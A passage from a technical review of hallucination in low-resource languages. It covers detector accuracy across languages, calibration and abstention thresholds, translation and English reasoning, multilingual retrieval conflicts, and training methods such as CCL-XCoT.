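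Detectors are also less reliable in these languages. Ralethe and Buys (2026) used four models to spot false statements in English, isiZulu, isiXhosa, Sepedi and Sesotho in *Multi-Hall-SA*. In the South African languages, the models missed 21.67% of the false statements they had caught in English and wrongly flagged 4.73% of the true statements they had judged correctly in English. Ralethe and Buys emphasise the misses, which were more numerous because half of their statements were false. If only 10 statements in 100 were false, switching from English would add about two misses and four false alarms. A hallucination rate not corrected for these errors would then probably be too high in isiZulu, but it would be too low in text with many hallucinations.

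### Why the results differ

Whether a study tested recall or reading doesn't explain the disagreement. Skills such as reading carry over between languages better than facts do, so resources should matter more when models answer from memory. But Obaid ul Islam and colleagues tested memory and found no effect, while Thoresen and Smart tested reading and found a large one. The unit of counting doesn't explain the disagreement either. Icelandic had a higher hallucination rate than English both per token and per answer, and Chataigner and colleagues found a gap per claim.

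Detector error is a better explanation for the gap between the two studies' results. In the 30-language study, the correction probably compressed the differences between languages and added large random errors to them. In the Icelandic study, the lack of a correction probably made the difference too large.

The questions probably contributed too. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues drew them separately from each language's Wikipedia, and only 186 Hindi articles met the requirements. In a small edition, the long, well-edited articles may be mostly about famous people and places. If so, the Sindhi questions were easier than the Hebrew ones. Chataigner and colleagues asked about the same people in every language, which makes their comparison fairer.

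Models may also avoid errors in a weak language by saying less, as SeaLLM did in Burmese. The 30-language study measured whether an answer's claims were correct, but not how much of the relevant information it contained. A short Sindhi answer that mostly repeats the question would get a low hallucination rate. The lack of a correlation with length is some evidence against this, but a long answer can still contain little information.

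The gap depends on model size. In Thoresen and Smart's results, the difference between English and Icelandic was 33 points per token for the smallest model and 13 for the largest. All the models in these comparisons are open and most are small, so the gap is probably narrower for the best commercial models of late 2026. Claude Fable 5.2's nearly equal exam results in Yoruba and English weakly support this.

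Hallucination rates therefore probably rise as resources shrink, at least for open models doing the same task in each language. The exact rates from these studies aren't comparable. Someone who needs a rate for Hausa can measure it by asking the same questions in Hausa and English, adding some on local subjects, and having speakers label a random sample of the answers in both languages. If the true rates per answer are 10% in English and 15% in Hausa, a study needs about 700 labelled answers in each language to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 200 in each, the margin of error on the difference is about ±6.5 points, which is larger than the 5-point difference.

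## Spotting unreliable answers and getting the model to abstain

A hallucination rate measures the share of a model's answers that are wrong, but doesn't identify which ones. A hallucination detector gives each answer a risk score, so an application can withhold the riskiest answers or replace them with "I don't know". Detectors can work in languages with little text, but the best ones usually need labelled answers in the target language. Even a good detector lets many errors through when most of the model's answers are wrong.

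### Three kinds of detector

One kind of detector is a classifier that reads the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Datta and colleagues asked each model about 2,000 training questions per task and language and marked every answer right or wrong. They recorded the activations in the last layer as the model produced the first token of each answer, then trained a small neural network to predict from these activations whether the answer was wrong. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) describes a simpler version, a linear probe, which multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. Both take little compute to run, but they need access to the activations, which developers of commercial models generally don't provide.

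A detector can also work from the answers alone. SelfCheckGPT measures agreement among sampled answers. The tester asks the question once with the model's randomness turned off, which gives the main answer, and then 20 more times with it turned on. A simple model of word frequencies in the 20 samples gives a probability for each word of the main answer, and the score is

score = 1 − exp(−average negative log probability)

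If the main answer is "Mertzon" and the samples give that word a probability of 80%, the score is 0.2, while a probability of 5% gives a score of 0.95. Datta and colleagues describe a high score as a sign of consistency, but by their formula it means there is little agreement between the samples and the main answer.

Semantic entropy compares the meanings of the sampled answers instead of their wording. Software turns each answer into a vector, groups answers whose vectors are similar, and adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group to get P. The score is

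entropy = −sum of P × log P over all groups

Suppose 14 of 20 equally probable Hindi answers name Mertzon, 4 name Albemarle and 2 name Harbor Beach. The entropy is 0.80, whereas it would be 0 if all 20 named the same town. If the 14 Mertzon answers were split evenly between two spellings, and the software counted these as different towns, the entropy would rise to 1.29. The answers would look less reliable even though their meaning hadn't changed.

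### How well detectors work outside English

Researchers usually rate detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 50% is no better than chance, and 100% is perfect. Datta and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five tasks. The table gives averages over the four models. Its AUROC figures are for a classifier that was trained and tested in the same language and reads the output of the last layer's attention step.

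| Task | Measure | English | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Accuracy | 77 | 64 | 32 | 28 | 26 |
| | AUROC | 80 | 74 | 70 | 71 | 70 |
| Countries | Accuracy | 78 | 51 | 34 | 28 | 27 |
| | AUROC | 83 | 88 | 78 | 83 | 78 |
| Official languages | Accuracy | 81 | 74 | 41 | 31 | 38 |
| | AUROC | 84 | 86 | 84 | 80 | 86 |
| Science exam questions | Accuracy | 61 | 54 | 42 | 42 | – |
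| | AUROC | 77 | 73 | 69 | 64 | – |
| Humanities exam questions | Accuracy | 66 | 56 | 46 | 42 | – |
| | AUROC | 76 | 73 | 66 | 62 | – |

On the three factual tasks, accuracy fell by about half or more in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, while the classifier's AUROC fell much less and sometimes rose. Evidently, the model's activations still carry information about whether an answer is right, even in languages where the model is usually wrong. Because the study counts every wrong answer as a hallucination, the classifier predicts errors in general, not just invented facts.

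Comparing percentage drops makes the detectors look more robust than they are, because accuracy can fall to zero while a useless detector still has an AUROC of 50. For capitals in Bengali, the classifier lost 30% of its margin above chance, while accuracy fell by 64%. That difference is still clear, but it almost disappears on the exam questions, where guessing gives 25% accuracy. On the humanities questions in Bengali, accuracy lost 59% of its margin above chance and AUROC lost 54%.

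Datta and colleagues suggest that detection holds up because the classifier chooses between only two labels, whereas the model chooses among a huge number of tokens. They point out that the classifier's predictions are about as confident in Urdu as in English. But a classifier can be equally confident in two languages without being equally accurate, so this doesn't explain much.

The marking rule sometimes rejects correct answers with variant spellings, which also affects the comparison. On the capitals task, it matched human judgement on only 80% to 82% of the 70-billion-parameter model's answers outside English. That model's measured accuracy in Hindi was 44%, but its true accuracy could therefore be around 60%. The classifier may also have partly learned to predict which names have several spellings.

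The detectors that work from answers alone did worse. SelfCheckGPT averaged 74 on capitals in English and 65 to 67 in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. On the exam questions in Hindi and Bengali, it was close to chance. For the two smallest models, semantic entropy's AUROC on capitals fell from 67 and 74 in English to between 53 and 62 in the three South Asian languages. Variant spellings may be part of the reason, since both methods can mistake them for disagreement.

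Bengali and Urdu still have far more text than many languages. *MultiHaluDet* (Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi, 2026) tested a more elaborate classifier in Amharic. On one set of questions, its AUROC was about 98 in English, 96 in French, 89 in Bengali and 76 to 78 in Amharic. These figures can't be compared with the table, because the models read existing answers, translated from English by Gemini, instead of writing their own. On the study's other set, the right answers were reference answers and the wrong ones came from a small language model, so the classifier could have learned to tell their styles apart. No Amharic speaker checked the translations. The decline from English to Amharic is probably real, but the scores likely overstate how well the classifier would work in everyday use.

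### When most answers are wrong

A detector with the same AUROC in two languages can be useful in one and nearly useless in the other. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 80 in both English and Bengali, and its threshold flags 72.4% of wrong answers and 27.6% of right ones. (These rates correspond to an AUROC of 80 if the risk scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width.) The model answers 1,000 questions in each language and gets 80% right in English and 30% in Bengali.

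| | English | Bengali |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 145 | 507 |
| Wrong answers missed | 55 | 193 |
| Right answers flagged | 221 | 83 |
| Right answers accepted | 579 | 217 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 9% | 47% |

Almost half of the accepted answers in Bengali will be wrong. A stricter threshold could reduce the share of wrong answers among them to 9%, but would leave only about 13 of the 1,000 answers. AUROC doesn't show this, because it doesn't depend on how common wrong answers are. For deciding whether to deploy a detector, it is more useful to know the share of accepted answers that are right and the share of questions the system still answers (its coverage).

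### Detectors trained in English

Datta and colleagues found that detectors trained on English, where labelled answers are easiest to get, mostly don't work well in other languages. On the capitals task, training the classifier on English instead of the target language lowered its average AUROC from 70 to 54 in Hindi, from 71 to 56 in Bengali and from 70 to 52 in Urdu. The paper gives the losses as at least 29%, 26% and 34%, but it divides each drop by the lower score. As shares of the original score, the losses are about 23%, 21% and 26%. Both sets of percentages understate the practical loss, because an AUROC of 50 is chance and the Urdu score is barely above it.

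The researchers then trained one classifier on all five languages, and its AUROC was 68 in Hindi, 71 in Bengali and 67 in Urdu. Labels in the target language therefore closed most of the gap. But this training set contained as many Hindi answers as the Hindi-only one, so the result doesn't show that labels from other languages reduce the number of Hindi labels needed.

Datta and colleagues illustrate the problem with a single activation. Suppose its value is around −5 for wrong English answers and 5 for right ones, but around 10 for wrong Urdu answers and −10 for right ones. Right and wrong answers are easy to separate within each language, but a rule learned from the English answers would misclassify nearly every Urdu answer.

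Transfer can be much better for some models. *CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) trained detectors on six models' answers to 772 questions in English and Arabic. GPT-4o marked the answers. The table gives the AUROC on Arabic test questions.

| Model | Detector trained on Arabic | Detector trained on English |
|---|---|---|
| SILMA 9B | 78.9 | 43.3 |
| ALLaM 7B | 64.7 | 50.7 |
| Ministral 8B | 79.4 | 63.4 |
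| Qwen 2.5 14B | 70.6 | 66.7 |
| Aya-23 8B | 76.0 | 73.4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 77.6 | 78.0 |

For Phi-4-mini, a detector trained on English labels did as well as one trained on Arabic labels. For SILMA, the English-trained detector did worse than chance, as in the reversed example. Surprisingly, the two worst results were for the models built specially for Arabic. Alansari and colleagues suggest that heavy training on Arabic leaves a model's English and Arabic representations less aligned.

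Unlike Datta and colleagues, Alansari and colleagues rescaled the measurements separately in each language, which may have helped. The detector's inputs then showed whether a value was high or low for Arabic. This rescaling requires Arabic answers but no labels, and it can correct a shift between languages but not a reversal. Because the results vary so much and the test had only 193 questions, an English-trained detector needs to be tested in the target language before anyone relies on it.

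### Tests with planted errors

Natural hallucinations are slow to collect and label, so some researchers make false statements by changing true ones. Ralethe and Buys took matching facts from South African government web pages in English and each of the four South African languages in their test. They then used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to change one detail in both languages: a time, a number, a place, or the name of a person or organisation. For example, "The Department of Home Affairs issues identity documents" became "The Department of Social Development issues identity documents". Two speakers of each language checked a sample of the changed statements, and 96% had the same change in both languages.

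Gemma 3 12B, the best of the four models tested, had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 86 in English and between 71 and 78 in the other languages. Half the statements were false, so flagging every statement as false would have scored 67. Llama 3.1 8B did worse than that in the South African languages, scoring between 51 and 59.

Gemma was best at spotting wrong numbers in the South African languages, with an F1 score of 83, and worst at spotting wrong names of people and organisations, at 68. When the researchers included as many as five related facts in the prompt, the score for names rose to 87. This suggests that the model could process the statements but often lacked the facts needed to check them. A real search system would find the right facts less reliably.

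In *Halluverse-M3*, Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern in English, Arabic, Hindi and Turkish. They had a language model change a name, change a relationship (such as the order of two events), or add an unsupported statement. Changed names were the easiest for models to recognise and added statements the hardest. On Hindi answers to questions, GPT-4o recognised 90% of the changed names but only 67% of the added statements. On Hindi summaries of conversations, the figures were 82% and 60%.

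The difference probably comes from the task. Abdaljalil and colleagues showed the models both the original and the changed text and asked only which type of error it contained. A model can notice that one name has replaced another without knowing which is right, whereas Ralethe and Buys's models had to know which department issues identity documents. *Halluverse-M3* therefore tests how well models classify known errors, and its scores are weak evidence of how many errors they would catch in ordinary use. GPT-4o also had an advantage because it had made the changes.

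Each altered statement contains exactly one planted error, while a model's own mistakes often come in groups and depend on each other, as Ralethe and Buys acknowledge. Some planted changes don't make the statement false. One of Ralethe and Buys's published examples changes "Pretoria" to "Durban" in "SASSA offices in Pretoria process social grant applications", but the agency has offices in both cities. Abdaljalil and colleagues' changes to relationships often produced bad grammar in Hindi and Turkish, and the annotators rejected those items. A planted error that leaves slightly odd grammar may be easier to detect than a natural one in fluent text. Planted errors are useful for comparing detectors across languages, but measuring how well a detector works on a model's own answers requires labelled samples of those answers.

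### Whether confidence matches accuracy

The easiest risk score to compute is the model's own confidence, usually the probability it gives to its answer. Confidence is calibrated if it matches accuracy, so that answers given a probability of 80% are right 80% of the time. A confidence threshold for abstaining that was chosen in English will work in Tamil only if the model's confidence falls along with its accuracy.

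Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, tested 25 models that choose among fixed options and report a probability for each option. On the same items in 13 other languages, average accuracy was 3.5 points lower than in English, but confidence was only 1.8 points lower. A confidence threshold that made accepted answers 95% accurate in English gave 90.6% accuracy in Swahili and 90.0% in Tamil. Out of 1,000 requests in each language, a system using the same threshold would accept about 850 in English, with 43 errors, and about 800 in Tamil, with 80 errors.

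A threshold set separately for Tamil can restore 95% accuracy, but then the system accepts only 60% of requests, partly because confidence is also worse at ranking answers in Tamil (AUROC 85.3, compared with 89.5 in English). Du and colleagues also tried temperature scaling, which uses labelled items to find one number that makes all the probabilities more or less extreme. With 500 items per language, it reduced the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy from 4.1% to 2.9%. Reusing the English number made the models underconfident in other languages.

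The loss may be larger for models that write free text. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports four sets of results in which the mismatch between confidence and accuracy was 6 to 19 points higher in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. In one set, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance in the low-resource group.

The confidence a model expresses in words has similar problems. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that 11% of GPT-4o's confidently worded answers were wrong in English and 18% in Mandarin. For two Llama models, confidently worded answers were no more accurate than hesitant ones. Mandarin has plenty of text, so these problems aren't limited to low-resource languages.

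*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports that instruction tuning on high-resource languages can raise a model's confidence in low-resource languages considerably, with little or no gain in accuracy. The paper recommends label smoothing, which trains the model towards probabilities slightly below 100%. In Du and colleagues' experiments, label smoothing slightly increased overconfidence in other languages relative to English, but the difference was small enough that they treat it as noise.

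### Getting the model to abstain

The simplest way to make a system abstain is to put a detector after the model and show a fixed message in the user's language whenever the risk score is too high. Kashmiri speakers, for example, can write the message, so the model doesn't have to learn to refuse in Kashmiri. Developers still have to set the risk threshold to suit the language.

*MKA* (2025) uses disagreement between languages to decide when to abstain. Software translates the question into several related languages, collects the model's answers, translates them back and compares their meanings. If they differ too much, the system abstains. The write-up, reprinted in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), reports a 15.5% improvement for English. The system would probably have abstained on the Irion County question, because the Hindi and Bengali answers named different towns. But it would also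 reject a correct answer in Hindi if the model answered incorrectly in Bengali or Urdu, and it needs a usable translation system for each language.

Training the model itself to abstain means teaching it to reply "I don't know" in the user's language and to identify which questions it can't answer in that language. The first ability probably carries over from English fairly well, but the results on confidence suggest that the second carries over less well. A model that learned in English to refuse below a certain level of confidence would refuse too rarely in Tamil, where its answers are less accurate at the same level of confidence.

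Du and colleagues' training experiments are indirect evidence that only some decisions learned in English carry over to other languages. Training a Qwen model in English to decide when a request needs a tool raised its accuracy on that task in Tamil from 70.7% to 91.3%. English training on recognising toxic text made no clear difference in Tamil, and English training on judging whether a passage is relevant lowered Tamil accuracy from 93.7% to 67.0%. Refusals learned in English therefore need separate testing in each target language.

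Claude Mythos Preview's many abstentions on ECLeKTic suggest that a model can abstain in several languages, but there could be large differences between languages that the published totals don't show. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of research on abstention, reports significant differences between high-resource and low-resource languages. A fair test counts unnecessary refusals as well as errors, because a model could avoid every hallucination in Hausa by refusing all questions in that language.

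### How many labels a detector needs

Setting a threshold takes the fewest labels. In Du and colleagues' study, answers accepted at the English threshold were about 92.5% accurate in other languages. Setting a new threshold with 50 labelled items per language raised this to 93.7%, and using 200 raised it to 94.7%. Using 500 raised it only slightly further, to 94.9%. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback* (2024) also set aside about 200 questions per language to adjust its methods. Free-text answers may need more labels because their confidence scores are usually less reliable.

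Training a classifier takes more labeled answers. Alansari and colleagues got AUROC scores between 65 and 79 on Arabic with about 580 training answers, and Datta and colleagues used about 2,000 per task and language. The two studies differ in too many other ways to show how much the extra labels helped, and Datta and colleagues don't report results with fewer labels.

The number of right answers in a labelled set can matter more than the set's total size. The smallest model in Datta and colleagues' study got only 5% of the country questions right in Urdu, so 2,000 labelled answers would include about 100 right ones. On a second Arabic test that Alansari and colleagues used, the published scores imply that Phi-4-mini got only about 9 of the 206 questions right. An AUROC based on so few right answers is very unstable, and *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* leaves out cases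 with fewer than 10 examples in the smaller class. If a detector with an AUROC of about 75 is tested on 200 answers, the margin of error is about 7 points when 30% of the answers are right and about 13 points when only 5% are.

A tester could use 200 labelled Kashmiri answers to set a threshold for a detector based on sampled answers, and another 200 to check roughly how well it works. A classifier would probably need at least several hundred more for training. Those labels would apply only to one model, because another model has different activations and makes different mistakes.

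## Choosing a remedy

Each remedy works on only some of the causes. Translating the question into English helps a model that misreads Yoruba, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned. Retrieving documents can supply missing facts, and reasoning in English can help with facts the model can recall only in English. These three remedies change only how the system answers, so a tester can try them on a few hundred questions before paying for training. Training takes longer and can degrade what the model has already learned.

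### Translating the question

In the simplest arrangement, software translates the question into English, the model answers in English, and software translates the answer back. *No One Fits All* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared this with asking in the original language, using exam questions in ten languages. It tested DeepSeek-V3.1, a large Chinese model, which did its own translating. *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning* (Kang and Kim, 2026) made the same comparison on easy mathematics problems, using the much smaller Qwen3-4B to answer and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to translate. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

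| Language | Exam questions, direct | Exam questions, translated | Mathematics, direct | Mathematics, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.4 | 86.0 | 86.9 | 92.8 |
| Bengali | 79.9 | 83.0 | 82.9 | 91.2 |
| Telugu | – | – | 66.7 | 81.9 |
| Sinhala | 72.0 | 80.0 | – | – |
| Swahili | 71.7 | 79.2 | 32.5 | 84.8 |
| Yoruba | 39.0 | 61.6 | 8.5 | 78.4 |
| Zulu | – | – | 8.0 | 88.5 |

The small model could evidently do the mathematics but couldn't understand the problems in Yoruba or Zulu. Even poor translations helped. Translation raised accuracy by 14.2 points on the 10% of exam questions with the worst translations, compared with 9.3 points overall, probably because most of those questions were in languages where accuracy without translation was lowest.

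Users would likely see smaller gains than these. Both tests were originally in English, so translating a question back into English largely restores its original wording, whereas a question that a Yoruba speaker writes has no English original. The answers were also multiple-choice options or mathematical results, so translating them back could not introduce errors. One of Wu and colleagues' results looks like a fault in the test. DeepSeek got 36% right in Korean when asked directly and 85% with translation. They attribute this to a lack of Korean training text, but Korean has plenty, and DeepSeek scored 78% with another Korean prompt. Without Korean, the average gain falls from 9.2 points to 4.9. The strongest models of late 2026 have even less to gain on such questions, since Claude Fable 5.2 already does nearly as well in Yoruba as in English.

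Translating every question doubled Kang and Kim's cost, from about $0.0019 to $0.0039 per question, and hardly changed the waiting time. To save money, they trained Qwen to call the translator only when it needed to. A correct answer earned one point, plus 0.1 if the model called the translator on a question where translation clearly helped, or minus 0.1 if it called the translator where translation didn't. The trained model translated 20% of questions and averaged 54.4% across four tests, compared with 55.4% with full translation and 44.9% with none. It also cost 7% less than the untrained model without translation, partly because its reasoning became shorter. On the easy Yoruba problems, however, it scored 56.3%, against 78.4% with full translation. The training may be worthwhile for a service that covers many languages, but a service that works only in Yoruba is better off translating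 everything.

If the prompt includes a document, it should be translated along with the question. In *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability*, Mitra and Agrawal (2026) found that translating only the question made it harder for models to use a passage left in the original language. With everything in English, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on reading questions in Urdu and Yoruba rose from 46% to 85%, slightly above the 82% it reached with both languages in the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B stayed at 44% in all three conditions. This is odd because it scored 82% in higher-resource languages, and the English versions should have been nearly the same for both groups of languages. On harder exam questions, both models were most accurate with both languages in the prompt, but Qwen's confidence became less well calibrated. A confidence threshold for abstaining therefore needs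 to be reset when the prompt language changes.

Translation often recovers only part of the loss. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) reports that a Llama model judged 18% of Romanian claims correctly, 51% after translation into English, and 80% of English claims. Translation can also introduce errors. In an example from *Prompt, Translate, Fine-Tune, Re-Initialize, or Instruction-Tune?* (2025), a well-known school problem about Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day, was translated back from Thai as "Janet's egg lays 16 pounds of eggs a day".

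### Reasoning in English and answering in the target language

A reasoning model doesn't need a separate translator if it is prompted to reason in English and write only the final answer in, say, Telugu. In *The Reasoning Lingua Franca*, Saji, Dabre and colleagues (2025) gave models an instruction and the first few words of the reasoning to make them reason either in English or in the question's language, then tested them on school arithmetic and 198 very hard science questions. Reasoning in English usually gave more correct answers, and its advantage was larger for harder questions and for languages with less text. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) reports a case in which a 7-billion-parameter model reasoning in English beat a 32-billion-parameter model reasoning in another language. Reasoning in English should also use far fewer tokens than reasoning in a language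 such as Amharic.

The main risk of reasoning in English is that the model misreads the question and then reasons correctly about the wrong problem. Saji and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to look for such cases among QwQ-32B's wrong answers. On the arithmetic problems, mistranslation caused 77% of the errors in low-resource languages and 30% in high-resource ones, though English reasoning still produced fewer errors overall. Some of these errors may come from the test itself, because Peter and colleagues found mistranslated questions in the same set of problems. If mistranslation causes most of a system's remaining errors, a better translator is the obvious next step.

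Both of these studies tested skills, and there is less direct evidence about facts. In Bandarkar and colleagues' tests, starting the reasoning with the key name in its original spelling helped only slightly, so reasoning in English may need to be combined with training.

### Retrieving documents

In retrieval, software searches a collection of documents and puts the most relevant passages into the prompt. Models read supplied text well, so the difficulty is finding the right passage. A collection in a low-resource language may not contain one.

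*Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports searches of Wikipedia in English and in the user's language. When the query was translated into English, the right passage was among the top 50 results for 27.6% of questions in Thai, up from 21.9%, and 23.6% in Arabic, up from 13.4%. Translation also raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score for overlap with the reference answer from 32 to 55 in Thai. The answers improved much more than the search results, so something else must have helped, perhaps facts the model had already learned in English.

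The questions also favoured English. English Wikipedia held the right passage for 73% of them, and none of the other editions listed held it for more than 2%. But Park and colleagues found that in several languages, about 20% of questions about a particular place or culture had the right page only in the local edition. A system for Thai users should search in both Thai and English, because an English-only search would miss some of the local facts they are most likely to ask it about.

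When the same information exists in English and the user's language, it is usually better to put the passage in the user's language in the prompt. *MLAIRE* (2026) reports that this improves answers and makes the model more likely to reply in that language. If only an English document exists, software can translate it. In *Quality-Aware Translation Tagging in Multilingual RAG system*, Moon, Kim and Verma (2025) scored each translation for meaning, grammar and fluency and included the scores so that the model could account for bad translations. This outperformed two other methods in Korean, Finnish and Chinese, though all three languages have far more text than Kashmiri. If a model reads the user's language badly, the English passage is probably safer.

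Sources can also disagree. *Where's Waldo?* (Ki, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether the language of a question decides which source a model follows. The researchers collected facts that had been added to French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali Wikipedia but were missing from the English article, and used them to write roughly 12,000 question-answer pairs. Each model saw both articles, with the question in either English or the other language. To rule out memory, they kept only facts that were newer than the model's training data and that the model got wrong without the articles.

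When the English article lacked the fact, GPT-5.5 and the other commercial models found it in the non-English article about equally often whichever language the question was in. Three open models with 8 billion parameters did 12 to 18 points worse when the question was in English. The researchers then added a conflicting version of the fact, such as a different date, to the English article. With this conflict, every model mostly followed the article in the language of the question. On average, the models gave the non-English article's version 56 points more often when asked in that language than when asked in English. Swapping the two versions reversed the direction of the effect.

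A Bengali user and an English user can get different answers from the same two documents, with no sign that the documents disagree. This is also a hidden drawback of translating questions into English, because the translation can change which source the model relies on. *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025) reports that models asked in English tend to cite English documents, especially when the alternative is in a language such as Bengali or Swahili.

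Ki and colleagues nearly removed the effect in the open models by training a small set of added parameters. In Llama 3.1, the gap fell from 63.0 to 1.5 points. The abstract calls this a 61.5% reduction, but it is 61.5 percentage points. However, the training needs examples with known answers, and it teaches the model to choose one version. When nobody knows which date is right, reporting both would be better. A simple check is to ask the question in both languages over the same documents and flag any difference between the answers.

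### Continued pretraining on target-language text

If a model reads and writes a language badly, developers can continue its pretraining on text in that language. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* (2025) gives results for Basque with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, an old model. It also uses Copain, a test of whether a model can pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt.

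| Training | Basque perplexity | Accuracy on Basque tasks | Copain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.64 | 27.4% | 44.7% |
| Basque and English text | 3.35 | 34.1% | 43.4% |
| Basque text only | 3.58 | 28.9% | 20.1% |

Training on Basque alone made the model almost as good at predicting Basque text as training on Basque and English together, but the model barely improved on the tasks and lost much of its ability to learn from a prompt. Developers therefore need to include English in the training data, and can't rely on perplexity to judge whether the training worked.

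None of these figures measures hallucination. Models probably learn a language more easily than facts from continued pretraining. In Gaber and colleagues' experiment with invented facts, models needed hundreds of readings to learn a fact well, and a small corpus may mention a local fact only once or twice. A model could then write better Basque without becoming much more accurate about the Basque Country, which would make its errors harder to notice. *Prompt, Translate, Fine-Tune, Re-Initialize, or Instruction-Tune?* compared five ways of adapting models to five low-resource languages. Putting examples in the prompt and translating into English generally did better than the methods that trained the model, which caused it to lose some of what it had learned before.

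### CCL-XCoT

In *CCL-XCoT*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) combined two kinds of training to reduce hallucination in Chinese, Malay and Tamil. They used Gemma-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and tested the models on facts about Singaporean culture.

The first stage is contrastive alignment, which pulls a sentence and its translation together while pushing other sentences away. For sentence i in English and its translation, the loss in one direction is

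−log [exp(sim(i, i) ÷ τ) ÷ sum of exp(sim(i, j) ÷ τ) over all translations j in the batch]

where sim is the similarity of the two representations and τ controls how strictly the loss treats near misses. Suppose a batch has four pairs, τ is 0.1 and the matching translation has a similarity of 0.8. If the other three translations have a similarity of 0.2, the loss is only 0.007. If they have a similarity of 0.7, it is 0.74, so training pushes them away. The researchers used 100,000 sentence pairs for each language and then 10,000 pairs of paragraphs. The models also kept predicting the next token, so that they wouldn't forget how to write. In this stage only the middle layers changed.

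The second stage is instruction tuning. Zheng and colleagues used 10,000 English-only examples to teach the models about Singapore. They used another 3,000 examples per language to train the models to reason in English, give a short English answer, then write the answer in the user's language. GPT-4o wrote the reasoning and language experts checked it.

Experts judged answers to 500 questions. They counted an answer as hallucination-free only if it was complete and contained no factual error, so a correct but partial answer counted as a hallucination. The table gives the percentage of hallucination-free answers.

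| Model and method | English | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, no added training | 85 | 42 | 50 | 24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary instruction tuning | – | 4 | 18 | 2 |
| The same, with retrieval | – | 58 | 52 | 31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, English reasoning steps only | – | 50 | 41 | 43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, full CCL-XCoT | 94 | 74 | 63 | 55 |
| Gemma-7B, ordinary instruction tuning | – | 9 | 16 | 1 |
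| Gemma-7B, full CCL-XCoT | – | 71 | 66 | 60 |

The often-quoted contrast between 85% in English and 24% in a low-resource language comes from the untreated 70-billion-parameter model. The treated 8-billion-parameter model beat it by 31 points in Tamil, but that is weak evidence about the effect of size, because only the smaller model had trained on thousands of examples about Singapore.

The starting point of 2% also makes the gain look larger than it is. More than 90% of the Tamil hallucinations after ordinary tuning had nothing to do with the question, which suggests that the model was mostly failing to follow questions in Tamil, whatever facts it had stored. Some of the improvement probably came from practising answers in Tamil. CrossIn, an earlier method that trains on translated examples, is a fairer comparison. It reached 26% in Tamil with the same Llama model. English reasoning steps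 alone reached 43%, and alignment added 12 points.

This result is in tension with the studies by Gaber and by Veitsman, in which alignment had little effect. Those studies tested alignment alone, whereas here the model also learned to go through English explicitly, and better alignment may have helped it read the Tamil question. The paper also understates the benefit of retrieval, describing its effect as modest in Chinese and Malay and poor in Tamil, though retrieval raised Llama's score from 4% to 58% in Chinese and from 2% to 31% in Tamil.

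The test covers one subject, which is unusually favourable because English is widely used in Singapore, so English text on its culture is easy to find. Even so, errors in details such as years, designers' names and road numbers remained common. Copying the method for Kashmiri would require 100,000 sentence pairs and several thousand checked examples. The English reasoning steps need no parallel text and produced most of the gain, so it makes sense to try them first.

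### When training on new facts causes hallucinations

Instruction tuning can itself cause hallucinations if the training answers contain facts the model doesn't know. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) called a fact known if the model got it right with every prompt they tried, and unknown if it never did. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on 8,000 questions of each kind, then tested it on other facts it had known before this training.

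| Training | Unknown facts learned | Accuracy on other known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | – | 95.8% |
| Known and unknown facts | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Both, changing only the attention layers | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Both, with self-distillation | over 93% | about 91% |

The model learned the question format in the first pass or two through the data without harming its other knowledge. The harm came later, as it began to memorise new facts. Training only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, let the model learn the format but almost none of the new facts. Self-distillation, which penalises the model when its predictions drift from those of an earlier copy of itself, preserved most of the old facts while the model learned new ones.

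The cause seems to be interference between similar names. After learning that an invented city called Bergadena was in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the new facts were about random codes instead of names, even a million of them did almost no damage. Mixing known facts back into the training data helps only partly, according to *How do language models learn facts?* (2025).

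There seems to be no direct test of this damage in a low-resource language. In the nearest study, *Uncovering inequalities in new knowledge learning by large language models*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) taught models 100 invented facts in each of 17 languages. GPT-4o-mini reached 80% accuracy after three passes in high-resource languages but needed eight in low-resource ones such as Tamil and Zulu. After it learned the facts in English, it answered 97% of the questions correctly in English and 19% in Zulu. Accuracy was higher when the facts were in the prompt, which is another reason to prefer retrieval for adding facts.

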